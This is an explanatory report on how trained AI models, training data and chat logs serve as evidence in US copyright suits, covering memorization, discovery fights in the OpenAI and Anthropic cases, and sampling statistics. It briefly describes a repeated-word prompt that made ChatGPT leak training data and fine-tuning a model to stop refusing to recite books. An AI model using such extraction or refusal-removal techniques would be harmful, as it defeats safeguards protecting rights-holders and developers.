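# Trained AI models as evidence in litigation and criminal investigation

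## What can a trained model be evidence of?

A trained AI model is a set of computer files that hold numbers called weights, often many billions of them. A developer produces the weights by running a learning procedure over a huge body of text, images or sound, called the training data. A user can then type a question and the model will produce a reply. Lawyers now treat all of this as possible evidence, and they most often want to find out what the developer trained the model on. A novelist who suspects that the training data included her book has no way to inspect it. At most, she can show that a chatbot sometimes produces sentences very like her own.

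Most of the disputes are American copyright cases. The latest map from the litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), shows 138 US suits on 29 August 2026, up from 65 nine months earlier in its *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI Companies in United States* (2025). The total includes cases that have settled or that the plaintiffs dropped, and a few suits against online collections of pirated books rather than AI developers. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, reports eight new AI copyright suits that month. Criminal investigators can use some of the same material, such as the stored record of what a suspect typed into a chatbot.

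### From training data to weights

A language model is a network of nodes arranged in layers. Each connection between nodes has a weight, which is roughly the strength of that connection. Software first splits the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then predicts the next token in a passage, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts the weights that contributed to any error. After trillions of tokens, the weights reflect many regularities in the data, some very general and some very specific. Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

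To produce a reply, the computer runs the user's prompt through the network and gets a probability for every possible next token. After "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales will give "time" a high probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. The pick is usually partly random, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), a computer scientist and a law professor, give the example of a prompt that makes a model reproduce a passage from its training data one time in ten. The weights are identical on all ten tries. Nine failures therefore do not show that the passage is absent, and an expert who reports a success should also report how many attempts it took.

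The material a model has memorized can't be looked up in an index and opened item by item, the way photographs in a folder can. A single weight may contribute to many unrelated outputs, and whatever allows a model to recite a passage is spread across a great many weights that also affect other outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann imagine an image model trained on Disney comic books. It may have no specific weight for Scrooge McDuck, and no command lists the panels it can reproduce or the prompts that would produce them. A litigant therefore generally has to choose a particular text and test whether the model can reproduce it.

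Developers have also concluded that the weights contain only patterns. When music publishers led by Concord sued Anthropic over song lyrics, Anthropic told the court that its Claude models store statistical correlations and "not the texts of the training data." Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that the word "pattern" is very broad. It covers the fact that every frame of 4K video is 3,840 pixels wide, but also the fact that "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, and a model with enough patterns of the second kind can reproduce the book. Weights can hold a text even though no human can read them by eye, just as a disk can hold a PDF that nobody could read by putting the disk under a microscope. This answer to the developers seems right about the technology, though whether weights that hold a text are legally a "copy" is a separate and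 contested question.

### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

People use "memorized" loosely, which causes trouble in court. Cooper and Grimmelmann define a model as having memorized a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Extraction is narrower and occurs when a user deliberately prompts the model for such a copy and gets it. Regurgitation occurs when a model outputs a near-exact copy of training data, whether or not the user wanted one.

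Every extraction is also a regurgitation, and every regurgitation is a sign of memorization, but a model may have memorized text that it never outputs. Google Books is an imperfect comparison. Google shows searchers short snippets of the books it has scanned and permanently withholds one page in ten, but its database contains every page.

Much of what looks like memorization falls outside the definition. For example, one user got an image generator to depict Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, England. The model plainly learned about Darth Vader from its training data, and the character's owners might have a complaint, but the picture isn't a copy of any training image because none shows that accident.

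A reply that only repeats text from the prompt is also not evidence of what was in the training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann gave ChatGPT the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and told it to repeat the text, which it did. It did equally well with a parody about a diner that they had just made up and that cannot have been in the training data. An extraction counts as evidence only if the reply contains words that the prompt did not, and enough of them that chance is not a serious explanation. Researchers often require a verbatim match of fifty tokens, about 25 English words.

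Extracting a passage from a model shows that the passage is in its weights, but failing to extract it may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt. OpenAI had said that it trained its ChatGPT models to avoid memorization. Then, in late 2023, a team led by Google DeepMind told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever and found that it eventually began to output unrelated passages of training data, which had been in the weights all along. No known method can guarantee that a model has not memorized something it was trained on, so the only good way for a developer to prove that a model has not memorized a text is to show that the text was never in the training data.

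### Three facts about one novel

Litigants try to prove that a work was in the training data, that a copy of it persists in the weights, or that the model's outputs reproduce it. These claims are easy to confuse. An invented novel, *The Lock-Keeper's Winter*, shows how one can be true without another.

Suppose the developer's training data includes a single copy of the e-book. The training run passes over it once, the weights shift very slightly, and nothing longer than a stock phrase can be recovered from them. No copy of the novel persists in the weights, but the author may still have a claim, because somebody had to copy the file to train on it.

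Now suppose the opening chapter had also appeared on hundreds of websites. The developer's web crawler collected it repeatedly, and the weights now hold it almost word for word. But the company's chatbot checks each draft reply against a database of copyrighted books and blocks anything that matches, so readers never see any of the copied text.

Finally, suppose the chatbot does print two pages of the novel. That sometimes settles the dispute, but the pages may not have come from the model's weights. Many chatbots use retrieval, which means that they fetch documents when a user asks a question, and this one may have just found the pages on the author's own website. It could then reproduce them even if neither its weights nor its training data contained any of the novel. Even if the pages did come from the weights, they may have reached the training data through a reviewer's long quotation,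 so the output alone would not prove an accusation that the company downloaded a pirated copy of the whole book.

### The material that can prove them

Five kinds of material come up in these cases. The table lists what each can show directly and what a court would have to infer.

| Material | Shows directly | Shows only by inference |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The work was in the training data | A copy persists in the weights; outputs reproduce the work |
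| Weights and checkpoints | A copy persists in the weights, once a test recovers the passage | The work was in the training data; users have received it |
| Outputs generated for the case | The system reproduces the work in reply to the prompts tried | The work was in the training data; a copy persists in the weights |
| Users' output logs | Replies to real users reproduced the work | The work was in the training data; a copy persists in the weights |
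| Internal records | The work was in the training data, if a record of the training run lists it | A copy persists in the weights; outputs reproduce the work |

The training data is the clearest evidence of what a model was trained on, but companies collect more data than they use. Proving that a book on the developer's server was used in training may require a processing script or an engineer's testimony.

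Experts usually examine a model's weights by prompting the model and reading its outputs, but having the weights gives an expert more control over the test than she would have with the public chatbot. She can run the model without retrieval and without the company's filters, which she can't do through the chatbot. The company may also change the chatbot service between her test and the trial. OpenAI altered its systems to resist the repeated-word prompt shortly after the researchers described it. With a checkpoint, she can test the version that was in use at the time in dispute.

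Plaintiffs usually start with outputs they generate for the case, because they don't need anyone's permission to make them. The New York Times relied heavily on such examples when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. When given part of an article on New York's taxi industry, GPT-4 had continued it for hundreds of words with only scattered changes: "yellow cabs" for "signature yellow cabs", and a missing sentence about Mayor Bill de Blasio. From this the newspaper alleged that the weights "encode retrievable copies" of its work. OpenAI replied that the Times had either told the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts, and that people don't normally use the product this way.

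That reply bears on how often ordinary readers get Times articles out of ChatGPT, which affects how much harm the newspaper can claim. It does little to explain how the model could continue an article with text that was not in the prompt. Users' output logs, which store the prompts and replies of people who had no lawsuit in mind, are better evidence of how often ordinary readers get the articles.

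Internal records range from lists of datasets to engineers' messages. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization*, an essay arguing that memorization should not rule out fair use, quotes an example from the song-lyrics case. In a motion, the publishers cited an internal Anthropic report according to which models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT." The report is strong evidence against a claim that the models never memorize, but a court would need other evidence to find that they had memorized a given song.

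### From complaint to trial

The stage of the case determines which of this material a party can use. A US civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges facts that would entitle her to win if true. At this point she typically has public documents and any outputs she has generated. If the judge does not dismiss the complaint, the case goes on to discovery, when each side must give the other relevant material. This is normally her first chance to see the training data, weights, output logs and internal records.

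Either side may then ask for summary judgment. A judge can grant this ruling without a trial if no genuine dispute remains about any fact that matters. If one does remain, a jury, or sometimes the judge alone, hears the evidence at trial and decides what happened.

The process is slow. The Authors Guild, a writers' organization, sued OpenAI in September 2023, three months before the Times. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases went to one judge in Manhattan, Sidney Stein. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial, and that on 6 November he allowed 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals.

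In a civil case, the plaintiff has to prove her facts by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. If the evidence leaves a jury thinking it about 70 percent likely that a novel was in the training data, the author has proved that point in a civil suit, but the jury would have to acquit if a criminal charge depended on the same fact.

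### Copying and fair use

Proving that a company copied a book does not prove that it broke the law. Under the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Feist*, a plaintiff must show that she owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of her work. A defendant that admits all the copying can still win if it proves fair use, a defense in Section 107 of the Copyright Act that makes some unauthorized copying lawful. Judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original.

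A model that reproduces a text word for word may not infringe copyright, because the text may not be protected. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the examples of an alphabetical list of the fifty states, which nobody owns, and Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, which is in the public domain. Length is also a poor guide to whether a text is protected. One court found that "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe the copyright in the film, and another found that the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant" had no protection. An expert's fifty-token match is good evidence of where a text came from, but it doesn't show whether copyright protects the text.

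A chapter regurgitated by a model tends to show copying, and it may also bear on fair use if readers could get the chapter from the chatbot instead of buying the book. Plaintiffs who concentrate on the copying can end up with no evidence of market harm. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over Meta's language models, Judge Vince Chhabria thought that an argument about AI-written books flooding the market might have won, but the authors had offered no evidence for it. Meta won summary judgment on fair use, and the law professor Contreras (2026) blames the authors' lawyers for that result. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in the same federal district, the court held that training on books was fair use but that building a general-purpose library out of pirated ones was not. The authors' best evidence in that case concerned where Anthropic had got its files, which no test on the finished model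 could have revealed.

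## Can a court make a developer open its training data and model weights?

A US court can make a developer open both, but judges have gone further with training data than with weights. They have made developers hand over entire datasets or let the other side's experts search them on the developer's machines. For models, they have ordered inspections, in which experts run tests while the developer keeps the weights. No court is publicly known to have made a developer hand over the weights of a model it keeps private.

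### Relevance and burden

Most discovery happens without a judge. One side sends a written request, and the other normally has 30 days to comply or object. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party ask to inspect, copy, test or sample documents and data that its opponent controls, and plaintiffs use it to seek access to training data and models. If the lawyers can't resolve an objection, the side that wants the material can ask the court to compel its opponent to provide it. A magistrate judge, who handles pretrial disputes for the judge in charge of the case, usually decides. Ona Wang is the magistrate judge in the Manhattan cases against OpenAI.

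Under Rule 26, a party may obtain material that is relevant to a claim or defense and "proportional to the needs of the case", unless a privilege protects it, such as attorney-client privilege. To judge proportionality, a court weighs the likely benefit of the material against the burden and expense of producing it. It also considers how much is at stake, what resources each side has and who has access to the information. The access factor favors people who sue AI developers, since usually only the developer has the training data.

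Relevance depends on what the plaintiff alleged, so a narrow complaint can prevent her from getting the data. Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Midjourney and other makers of image generators. Their copyright claims against Midjourney concerned images listed in public datasets from an organization called LAION, the largest of which links to 5.85 billion images. The artists then requested all of Midjourney's training data. Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused in her *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025). She reasoned that the artists had alleged copying from LAION and could not use discovery to look for claims they hadn't made.

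The artists also expected Midjourney to argue that its use was fair because their pictures were a tiny fraction of its training data, and they wanted the whole collection so that they could respond. Cisneros replied that the relevant fair-use factor compares the amount copied with the artist's own work as a whole, so the size of Midjourney's collection is irrelevant. She added that if the artists only wanted to know how large the collection was, they could ask Midjourney in writing. She left them free to try again if they could explain why the content of the other datasets mattered. Her ruling depended on how the artists' lawyers had drafted the complaint, so it offers little protection to a developer whose opponent has alleged copying from any source.

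A plaintiff has to explain why the material she requests is relevant, even when the reason seems obvious. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over Meta's Llama models, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) denied a request for documents about the models' ability to write fiction because the plaintiffs had not said how the documents were relevant.

The same authors had more success in January 2025. They suspected that Meta had used copyrighted works to build some of the data for fine-tuning Llama, which means training the finished model further on a smaller, more selective set of data. According to eDiscovery Today's *Request for AI Training Data Partially Granted by Court* (2025), Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to produce the fine-tuning datasets for a safety category called "Intellectual Property". The authors had shown that these datasets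 might contain their books, and Hixson thought that they were "entitled to learn if that in fact happened" without having to prove it first. The law firm Debevoise explains in *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) that he refused to make Meta produce raw data as well because the datasets were so large.

Hixson was also unhappy with Meta's account of its own search of the training data. Mealey's *Magistrate Judge Rejects Meta’s ‘False Dichotomy,’ Faults Some AI Discovery* (2025) quotes him calling the company's answers "hopelessly vague". Meta later told the court that it had set aside relevant documents and failed to produce them. According to a later *Discovery Order* by Hixson, Judge Vince Chhabria had each side propose a remedy, promised to adopt the more reasonable proposal, and chose the authors'.

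The broadest of these orders came ten days after Hixson's, in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, another authors' suit in California. OpenAI had already produced two datasets it called LibGen 1 and LibGen 2, which the authors alleged contained pirated copies of their books. They also wanted all of "English Colang", a dataset that OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. OpenAI offered only the documents in it of 20,000 words or more, which would include most complete novels but miss short stories, long excerpts and books split into chapters. The court ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset in its original format.

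### Trade secrets and outsiders

Developers say their training data is a trade secret, and judges tend to accept this. That rarely settles whether they must disclose it, because Rule 26 also allows a court to issue a protective order limiting who may see the material and what they may do with it. A typical order admits outside lawyers and approved experts but not the plaintiff, who might be a competitor.

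In *Tremblay*, the judge let OpenAI keep the size and technical specifications of English Colang out of the public record and had the parties write a security protocol, also under seal. In the *New York Times* case, the court let the newspaper's side examine ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection, according to Debevoise. Wang also pointed to the protective order when she made OpenAI produce 20 million users' chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025).

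Companies that are not part of the lawsuit hold some of the evidence, such as a firm that sold a dataset or hosted a training run. A party can subpoena them under Rule 45. The recipient can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena, and the court must protect the recipient from undue burden. In August 2025, in a lawsuit by authors against MosaicML and its owner Databricks, a magistrate judge in California ordered Microsoft to produce documents about deals to license training material. The documents were relevant to whether a market for such licenses exists and to the authors' damages, according to Mealey's in *Magistrate Judge* (2025).

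Proportionality also limits developers' requests. OpenAI asked for written answers, expert material and deposition transcripts from the authors' case against Meta. A judge refused the request in February 2025 because this "broad swath of information" was disproportionate to OpenAI's needs in its own case, according to Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight* (2025).

### What each level of access is worth

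The novelist who wrote *The Lock-Keeper's Winter*, the invented book from the previous section, can query the developer's hosted model without a court order, as any customer can. If she types in a page of the book and the model returns the next page, she has good evidence. If it doesn't, she learns little. She also pays for each query, and the developer can see what she tries.

The next level of access is to the probabilities the model gives each possible next token. Some hosted services return these for only a few of the most likely tokens, and others don't return them at all. The probabilities can reveal that a model has nearly memorized a passage even if it seldom outputs it. If the model gives each correct token in the next fifty a probability of 90 percent, the chance that it produces all fifty in a row is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about one in 190. If the author could only read replies,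 she could send the prompt fifty times and still have about a three in four chance of seeing no full match. With the probabilities, her expert can run the true text through the model once and calculate the figure directly. If each probability were only 10 percent, as it might be for a passage that wasn't in the training data, the chance would be one in 10 to the power of 50.

An expert who has the weights can do this calculation for every page of the book and every version of the model the developer has kept. She can also change the model, for instance by training it a little further so that it no longer refuses to recite books. But the developer has a serious objection to giving her a copy, because the weights of a private model are most of what the company sells. If someone leaked them, anyone with enough computing power could run the model, and the leak couldn't be undone. An expert who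 can run the model freely on the developer's own machines gets most of the same benefit without that risk, provided that the developer doesn't limit or watch her tests. For most plaintiffs, the terms of the inspection therefore matter more than who holds the weights.

To find out whether the book was absent from the training data, she needs to search the data itself, because none of these tests can show that. A good search can also show how many copies the data contains and whether they came from a pirate site or from a reviewer's long quotations. The size of the data makes searching difficult, as the newspapers found when they tried to search OpenAI's.

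### The sandbox in San Francisco

The easiest way for a plaintiff to find out what a developer trained on is to compel the developer to say. Under Rule 36, a party can send its opponent a list of statements to admit or deny. An admission settles the point for the rest of the case, and a statement that the opponent ignores for 30 days counts as admitted. The writers in the Authors Guild case asked OpenAI to admit, work by work, that it had trained its GPT models on their books. In February 2024, the Times asked for documents about the use of its articles in training and a list of every item in the training datasets. OpenAI offered instead to let the newspapers inspect the data.

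Wang took this up at a hearing on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's lawyer told her that it did "not currently have tools" to search the datasets efficiently and that a search would take either side a very long time. Wang asked why it would be more efficient for the plaintiffs to do the searching, but she accepted the arrangement. She ordered OpenAI to set up what she called a "sandbox", a tightly controlled environment in a single room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs' experts could search on laptops that OpenAI supplied. The News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of news organizations led by the Times, quote the lawyer in a motion alleging that OpenAI could search all along. OpenAI has accused them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

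OpenAI also sought discovery from the Times. It asked for the newspaper's failed attempts to get articles out of ChatGPT, which would have shown how many tries each example in the complaint took. A lawyer for the Times said that the newspaper would not rely on those attempts and that what mattered was how the average person uses ChatGPT. Wang denied the motion. OpenAI also asked for reporters' material to show which parts of the articles were original. Wang denied that too, but said OpenAI could ask again if it told the Times which works it had trained on, according to Courthouse News' *Newspaper publishers hash out discovery with OpenAI, Microsoft in copyright suit*. This gave OpenAI a reason to volunteer information that the newspapers were struggling to get.

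The two sides agreed on rules for the sandbox on 4 October 2024, and by the end of the month they were blaming each other for its problems. In a joint letter with OpenAI dated 1 November, The New York Times and Daily News told Wang that they had faced nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week. (The Daily News is one of eight regional papers that sued together in April 2024.) They said OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches in progress. Their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days in the sandbox and were "nowhere near done".

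In its half of the letter, OpenAI disputed this account and rejected the word "sandbox". It said it had put several hundred terabytes of text on a storage system for the plaintiffs, built a powerful virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on shared hardware) to search it, and installed hundreds of software tools. According to OpenAI, the newspapers' consultants had caused the interruptions themselves by overwhelming the system with badly formed searches, and the trouble stopped once they managed their computing resources better. OpenAI said the consultants had also asked for software to manipulate maps and audio, and for some programs that did not exist. It pointed out that the data had been available since June and that it had offered to run some searches for the plaintiffs.

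It is hard to tell from the letter who broke what. Both sides agreed that the searches were finding a great deal. The newspapers reported "millions" of their works in the training data, and OpenAI acknowledged "millions of hits". Works and hits may not be the same thing, since a single article on forty websites could produce forty hits.

The newspapers asked Wang to make OpenAI identify and admit which of their works it had used for each of eight families of models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4o. OpenAI answered that the newspapers had listed nearly 20 million works, which brought their requests for admission to almost 500 million. It also argued that they had gone to Wang too early, because its deadline to respond was still three weeks away. OpenAI was probably right about the timing. The number of requests is a weaker objection than it sounds, because nobody would research the answers one at a time.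 If OpenAI could search the data in bulk, software could fill in most of them. If it couldn't, the newspapers would have the same trouble searching the data in the sandbox.

Then, on 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased "all of News Plaintiffs' programs and search result data" on one of the newspapers' two virtual machines, according to a letter from the newspapers' lawyers quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. The lawyers said they had no reason to think that this was deliberate. *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (Yadav, 2024) reports that the recovered files were incomplete and that the newspapers could not use them to trace where their articles had gone. The newspapers had to redo the work from scratch.

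OpenAI describes the events differently in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, its running account of the case. It says the Times asked for a change to one machine's setup, and that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive the Times was "incorrectly using" to store its searches. OpenAI maintains that no actual data was lost and that the Times only had to run the searches again.

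Much of both accounts could be true. OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged that file names had been lost along with the folders, and a surviving search result is nearly useless as evidence if nobody can tell which dataset it came from. Neither side suggested that the training data itself was damaged. The loss still delayed the newspapers, which had already spent weeks on these searches and say they then spent another three months negotiating over searches for OpenAI to run for them.

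### Paying to question a model

The newspapers also wanted to test the GPT models directly. OpenAI reportedly proposed capping their testing at $15,000 in query credits, while the Times estimated that it needed $800,000 worth. The Times's lawyer had said that more than ten million works were at issue. For ten million works, the Times's estimate comes to eight cents per work and OpenAI's cap to about 0.15 cents.

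The newspapers could have got a good estimate of the share of their articles that a model has memorized by testing a random sample of ten thousand, and OpenAI's cap would have allowed $1.50 for each. But a sample can't identify which of the other articles are in the weights, and a plaintiff who claims that a model contains a copy of her work needs evidence about that work. A cap on queries therefore limits which claims she can prove as well as how precisely.

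After a hearing on 3 December 2024, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers one week of free searches rather than a budget, and the newspapers then inspected its commercial models on those terms. The Daily News (2025) and its fellow plaintiffs describe this in a March 2025 motion. By then they were asking for a model that the inspection had left out.

That model was Deucalion, a version of GPT that Microsoft had fine-tuned and used in its Copilot chatbot. Microsoft refused to open it, arguing that users never had "direct access" to the model because other software stood in between. This is a reasonable point about what users received, but it doesn't address the newspapers' other claim, that the weights themselves contain copies of their articles.

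The same motion shows that a plaintiff who names a product in her complaint may have to argue over whether discovery covers each new version of it. Wang had limited discovery to Microsoft products named in the complaints. Microsoft had replaced Copilot with a "refreshed" version on 1 October 2024, but the newspapers learned only in February 2025 that the output logs they had been discussing covered just the old one. Microsoft argued that the new Copilot was a different product with a different software architecture, while the newspapers argued that it had the same name, still ran on GPT models and still reproduced their articles.

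Wang has denied some of the plaintiffs' discovery requests. In October 2025 the authors asked to inspect the Bing Index, which Microsoft's search engine uses to find web pages and Copilot draws on for its answers. She denied the motion in *Opinion & Order Re* (2025), though without prejudice, so they could ask again. Weld (2026) reports in *Judge Mostly Rejects Discovery Requests In OpenAI MDL* that in January 2026 she largely rejected further requests from authors and publishers to expand discovery against OpenAI.

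The parties in these disputes could make progress without a court order to hand over model weights. The writers suing Meta could download Llama's weights because Meta publishes them. The newspapers got a week of access to OpenAI's models, and in their motion over Deucalion they sought access from Microsoft to inspect the model rather than a copy of it. The parties file many of their security protocols under seal, so a judge may have ordered a handover without the public knowing.

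## What can users' chat logs show?

Chat logs can show what a product gave its users. A lawyer who finds a newspaper article in a log knows that a user received it, which no test on the model can establish. Logs are much weaker evidence of what was in the training data, because the words in a reply can come from other sources.

### Where a quoted passage came from

Suppose a log contains a reply with a full page of *The Lock-Keeper's Winter*. The user may have pasted the page into the prompt and asked ChatGPT to correct the spelling. An expert can check this by reading the prompt, if it was kept with the reply. ChatGPT may also have retrieved the page from an outside source, which is harder to rule out because the user never sees the retrieved text.

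*Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI's September motion for summary judgment against the news organizations, describes the company's retrieval feature, Browse. ChatGPT turns the user's question into a search query and gets back a list of results with short snippets. It then requests some of the pages and uses excerpts from them to write its answer. A publisher may have a claim if a reply copies its article this way, and the news organizations make a separate claim about Browse.

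Dates can help separate retrieval from memorization. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and OpenAI added Browse in early 2023, so a long quotation in a chat from December 2022 almost certainly came from the weights unless the user pasted it in. If the newspaper published the article after OpenAI finished collecting the training data, the weights can't be the source. In other cases, the expert needs a record of whether the system ran a search. Even if that record exists, it may be hard to interpret. The News Plaintiffs quote OpenAI as saying that it has no documentation explaining all the fields in its logs.

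### From 120 million conversations to 20 million

The news organizations began asking OpenAI for output logs in May 2024. OpenAI said that it could not readily search them and that the parties would have to work from a sample. The plaintiffs asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the plaintiffs accepted while reserving the right to ask for more.

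OpenAI then spent two and a half months removing names and other identifying details. When it had nearly finished, it told the plaintiffs it would not hand over the whole sample and proposed to search it for relevant conversations instead, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025). A keyword search would miss any reply that reproduced an article without naming the newspaper. It would also leave out the conversations an expert needs to calculate how common copying is.

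Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs on 7 November 2025. In her *Order* (2025), she pointed out that OpenAI had relied on the song-lyrics case, *Concord v. Anthropic*, for its sampling method. She thought OpenAI had failed to explain why a later order in that case, which gave the music publishers an entire sample of five million records, was not equally instructive. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter a week later that Anthropic had offered those records without filtering them for relevance, so the judge there never had to rule on whether they should be filtered. That is a fair reading of the precedent, but the plaintiffs still need the unfiltered sample.

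OpenAI also took its objections to Judge Sidney Stein. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that the plaintiffs had conceded that only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, might support their claim of verbatim copying. On 2 December, Wang refused to reconsider her order and, as eWeek reports, found the sample relevant to damages and fair use as well as to copying. A judge who has to decide whether ChatGPT replaces newspapers also needs to know how people use it in conversations that involve no copying. OpenAI now relies on those conversations too, since its best statistic, discussed below, divides a small number of matches by all 20 million.

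### The privacy objection

Millions of people with no part in the lawsuit wrote these conversations, and OpenAI argued that handing them over would expose private matters. The concern is real even after a company removes the names, because a user may describe her illness, employer and town in a single chat.

Wang answered that the plaintiffs would receive a small fraction of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI holds, with identifying details removed and under the case's protective order. Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes him as finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents. He found the privacy interest weaker than in a government wiretap case OpenAI had cited, because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI.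 He added that OpenAI had identified no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery possible. A district judge overturns this kind of order only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law, so Stein did not have to decide whether he would have weighed privacy and relevance the same way.

### Redactions and older logs

OpenAI had produced the sample on 15 December, before Stein ruled, but the plaintiffs could barely use it because an AI redaction tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. According to the News Plaintiffs, Wang put this at over a thousand per log at a hearing on 15 January and told OpenAI that it had made the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the end of fact discovery. The plaintiffs say that many remain, including some that cover their own names and web domains. An expert would look for those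 names and domains to tell whether a passage came from retrieval.

The plaintiffs were also learning that OpenAI had larger collections of chats. They say that by June 2023 it had gathered 78 million conversations, with personal details already removed, for Project Giraffe, its internal work on regurgitation. There was another set of 10 million. OpenAI objected that these collections were incomplete, unrepresentative and from the same source as the 20 million. On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs predated OpenAI's filter to block regurgitation of books and news articles.

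Two months later OpenAI told the plaintiffs that the 78 million conversations had been available to them since April 2025, on the machine it had set up for inspecting training data. The plaintiffs reply that this makes no sense, given how long OpenAI had fought against producing the conversations.

The older logs matter because later ones can't contain an article that the filter blocked. The plaintiffs complain that the two older collections contain no retrieval conversations, which makes them useless for the claims about Browse. But this absence helps with the claims about training, because any article in those logs came from either the model's weights or the user, and the prompt will usually show which.

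### How many conversations are enough?

In the *Concord* case, music publishers wanted to know how often people used Claude for song lyrics. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen accepted that searching six months of conversations raised problems of feasibility and burden, so she ordered Anthropic to produce a statistically significant sample, with every output paired with its prompt. *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (van Keulen, 2025) explains the statistics behind the sample and bars Anthropic from later arguing that it was unrepresentative.

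The two sides could not agree on its size. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers asked for 24.5 million records and Anthropic offered one million. Both used the same method, known as Cochran's formula. If *p* is the share of records expected to be relevant and *r* is the acceptable margin of error as a fraction of that share, the number of records needed for 95 percent confidence is

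n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × r²)

The publishers and Anthropic were both willing to assume that 0.006 percent of records were relevant, or 60 in a million. The publishers wanted a margin of error of 5 percent, and Anthropic proposed 25 percent. Because the formula for sample size divides by the square of the margin, the publishers' smaller margin would require 25 times as many records.

In the *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Van Keulen chose a margin of about 11.3 percent and ordered five million prompt-output pairs, which is consistent with the 5.01 million the formula gives for that margin. A sample of that size should contain about 300 relevant records, give or take 34, while Anthropic's proposed sample would have contained about 60, give or take 15. She noted that the experts' ranges overlapped between 10 and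 25 percent. She also thought less of Anthropic's expert, whose declaration cited an article under the wrong title and authors, which Claude had made up while formatting the reference.

Half of the records had to come from 22 September to 18 October 2023, before the publishers' lawsuit, and half from the five months after it. This gives each period enough data for a comparison, but the combined sample does not reflect Claude's overall use. Calculating the overall rate would require weighting each half by the number of conversations in its period.

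Van Keulen also considered that some of the users in a log may be litigants. The publishers had run thousands of prompts themselves, and they said that one of Anthropic's founders had used Claude to look for their lyrics. Van Keulen required Anthropic to identify its own employees and any prompts it knew were the publishers'. Anthropic could replace all other users' names with codes, as long as it kept a key. An expert can then exclude the lawyers' tests when estimating what ordinary customers do.

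### Twenty-four matches

OpenAI's expert searched the 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the news organizations' works and found 24 verbatim reproductions. OpenAI repeated the figure in a 23 October 2026 brief, which PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes. The plaintiffs want Stein to rule in their favor on training, and OpenAI says they are confusing training with browsing.

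Twenty-four matches in 20 million conversations is a rate of 1,200 per billion. With so few matches, even a random sample leaves a wide range of plausible rates, from about 770 to 1,790 per billion. The margin of error is around 40 percent, far wider than in *Concord* despite a sample four times as large, because the event is 50 times rarer than the one Van Keulen assumed. The 120 million conversations that the plaintiffs first requested would have cut the margin to about 16 percent.

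Better precision would probably not have changed the argument much. OpenAI can call 1.2 reproductions per million conversations negligible, while the plaintiffs can point out that ten billion conversations at that rate would contain 12,000 reproductions, and OpenAI holds tens of billions. The length of the matches helps OpenAI more. The longest verbatim passages reported were 29 and 43 words, and few people would cancel a newspaper subscription because ChatGPT could give them 43 words of an article.

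The plaintiffs object that the sample is skewed because OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations originally selected, some because it had deleted them, and the replacements included too few retrieval chats. This could greatly affect the claims about Browse, but it matters less for the overall rate of verbatim copying. Even if the missing two million conversations had matches at ten times the rate of the rest, the total would have risen only from 24 to about 46. The sample also covers only consumer ChatGPT, so it can't show what businesses received when they used OpenAI's models through their own software.

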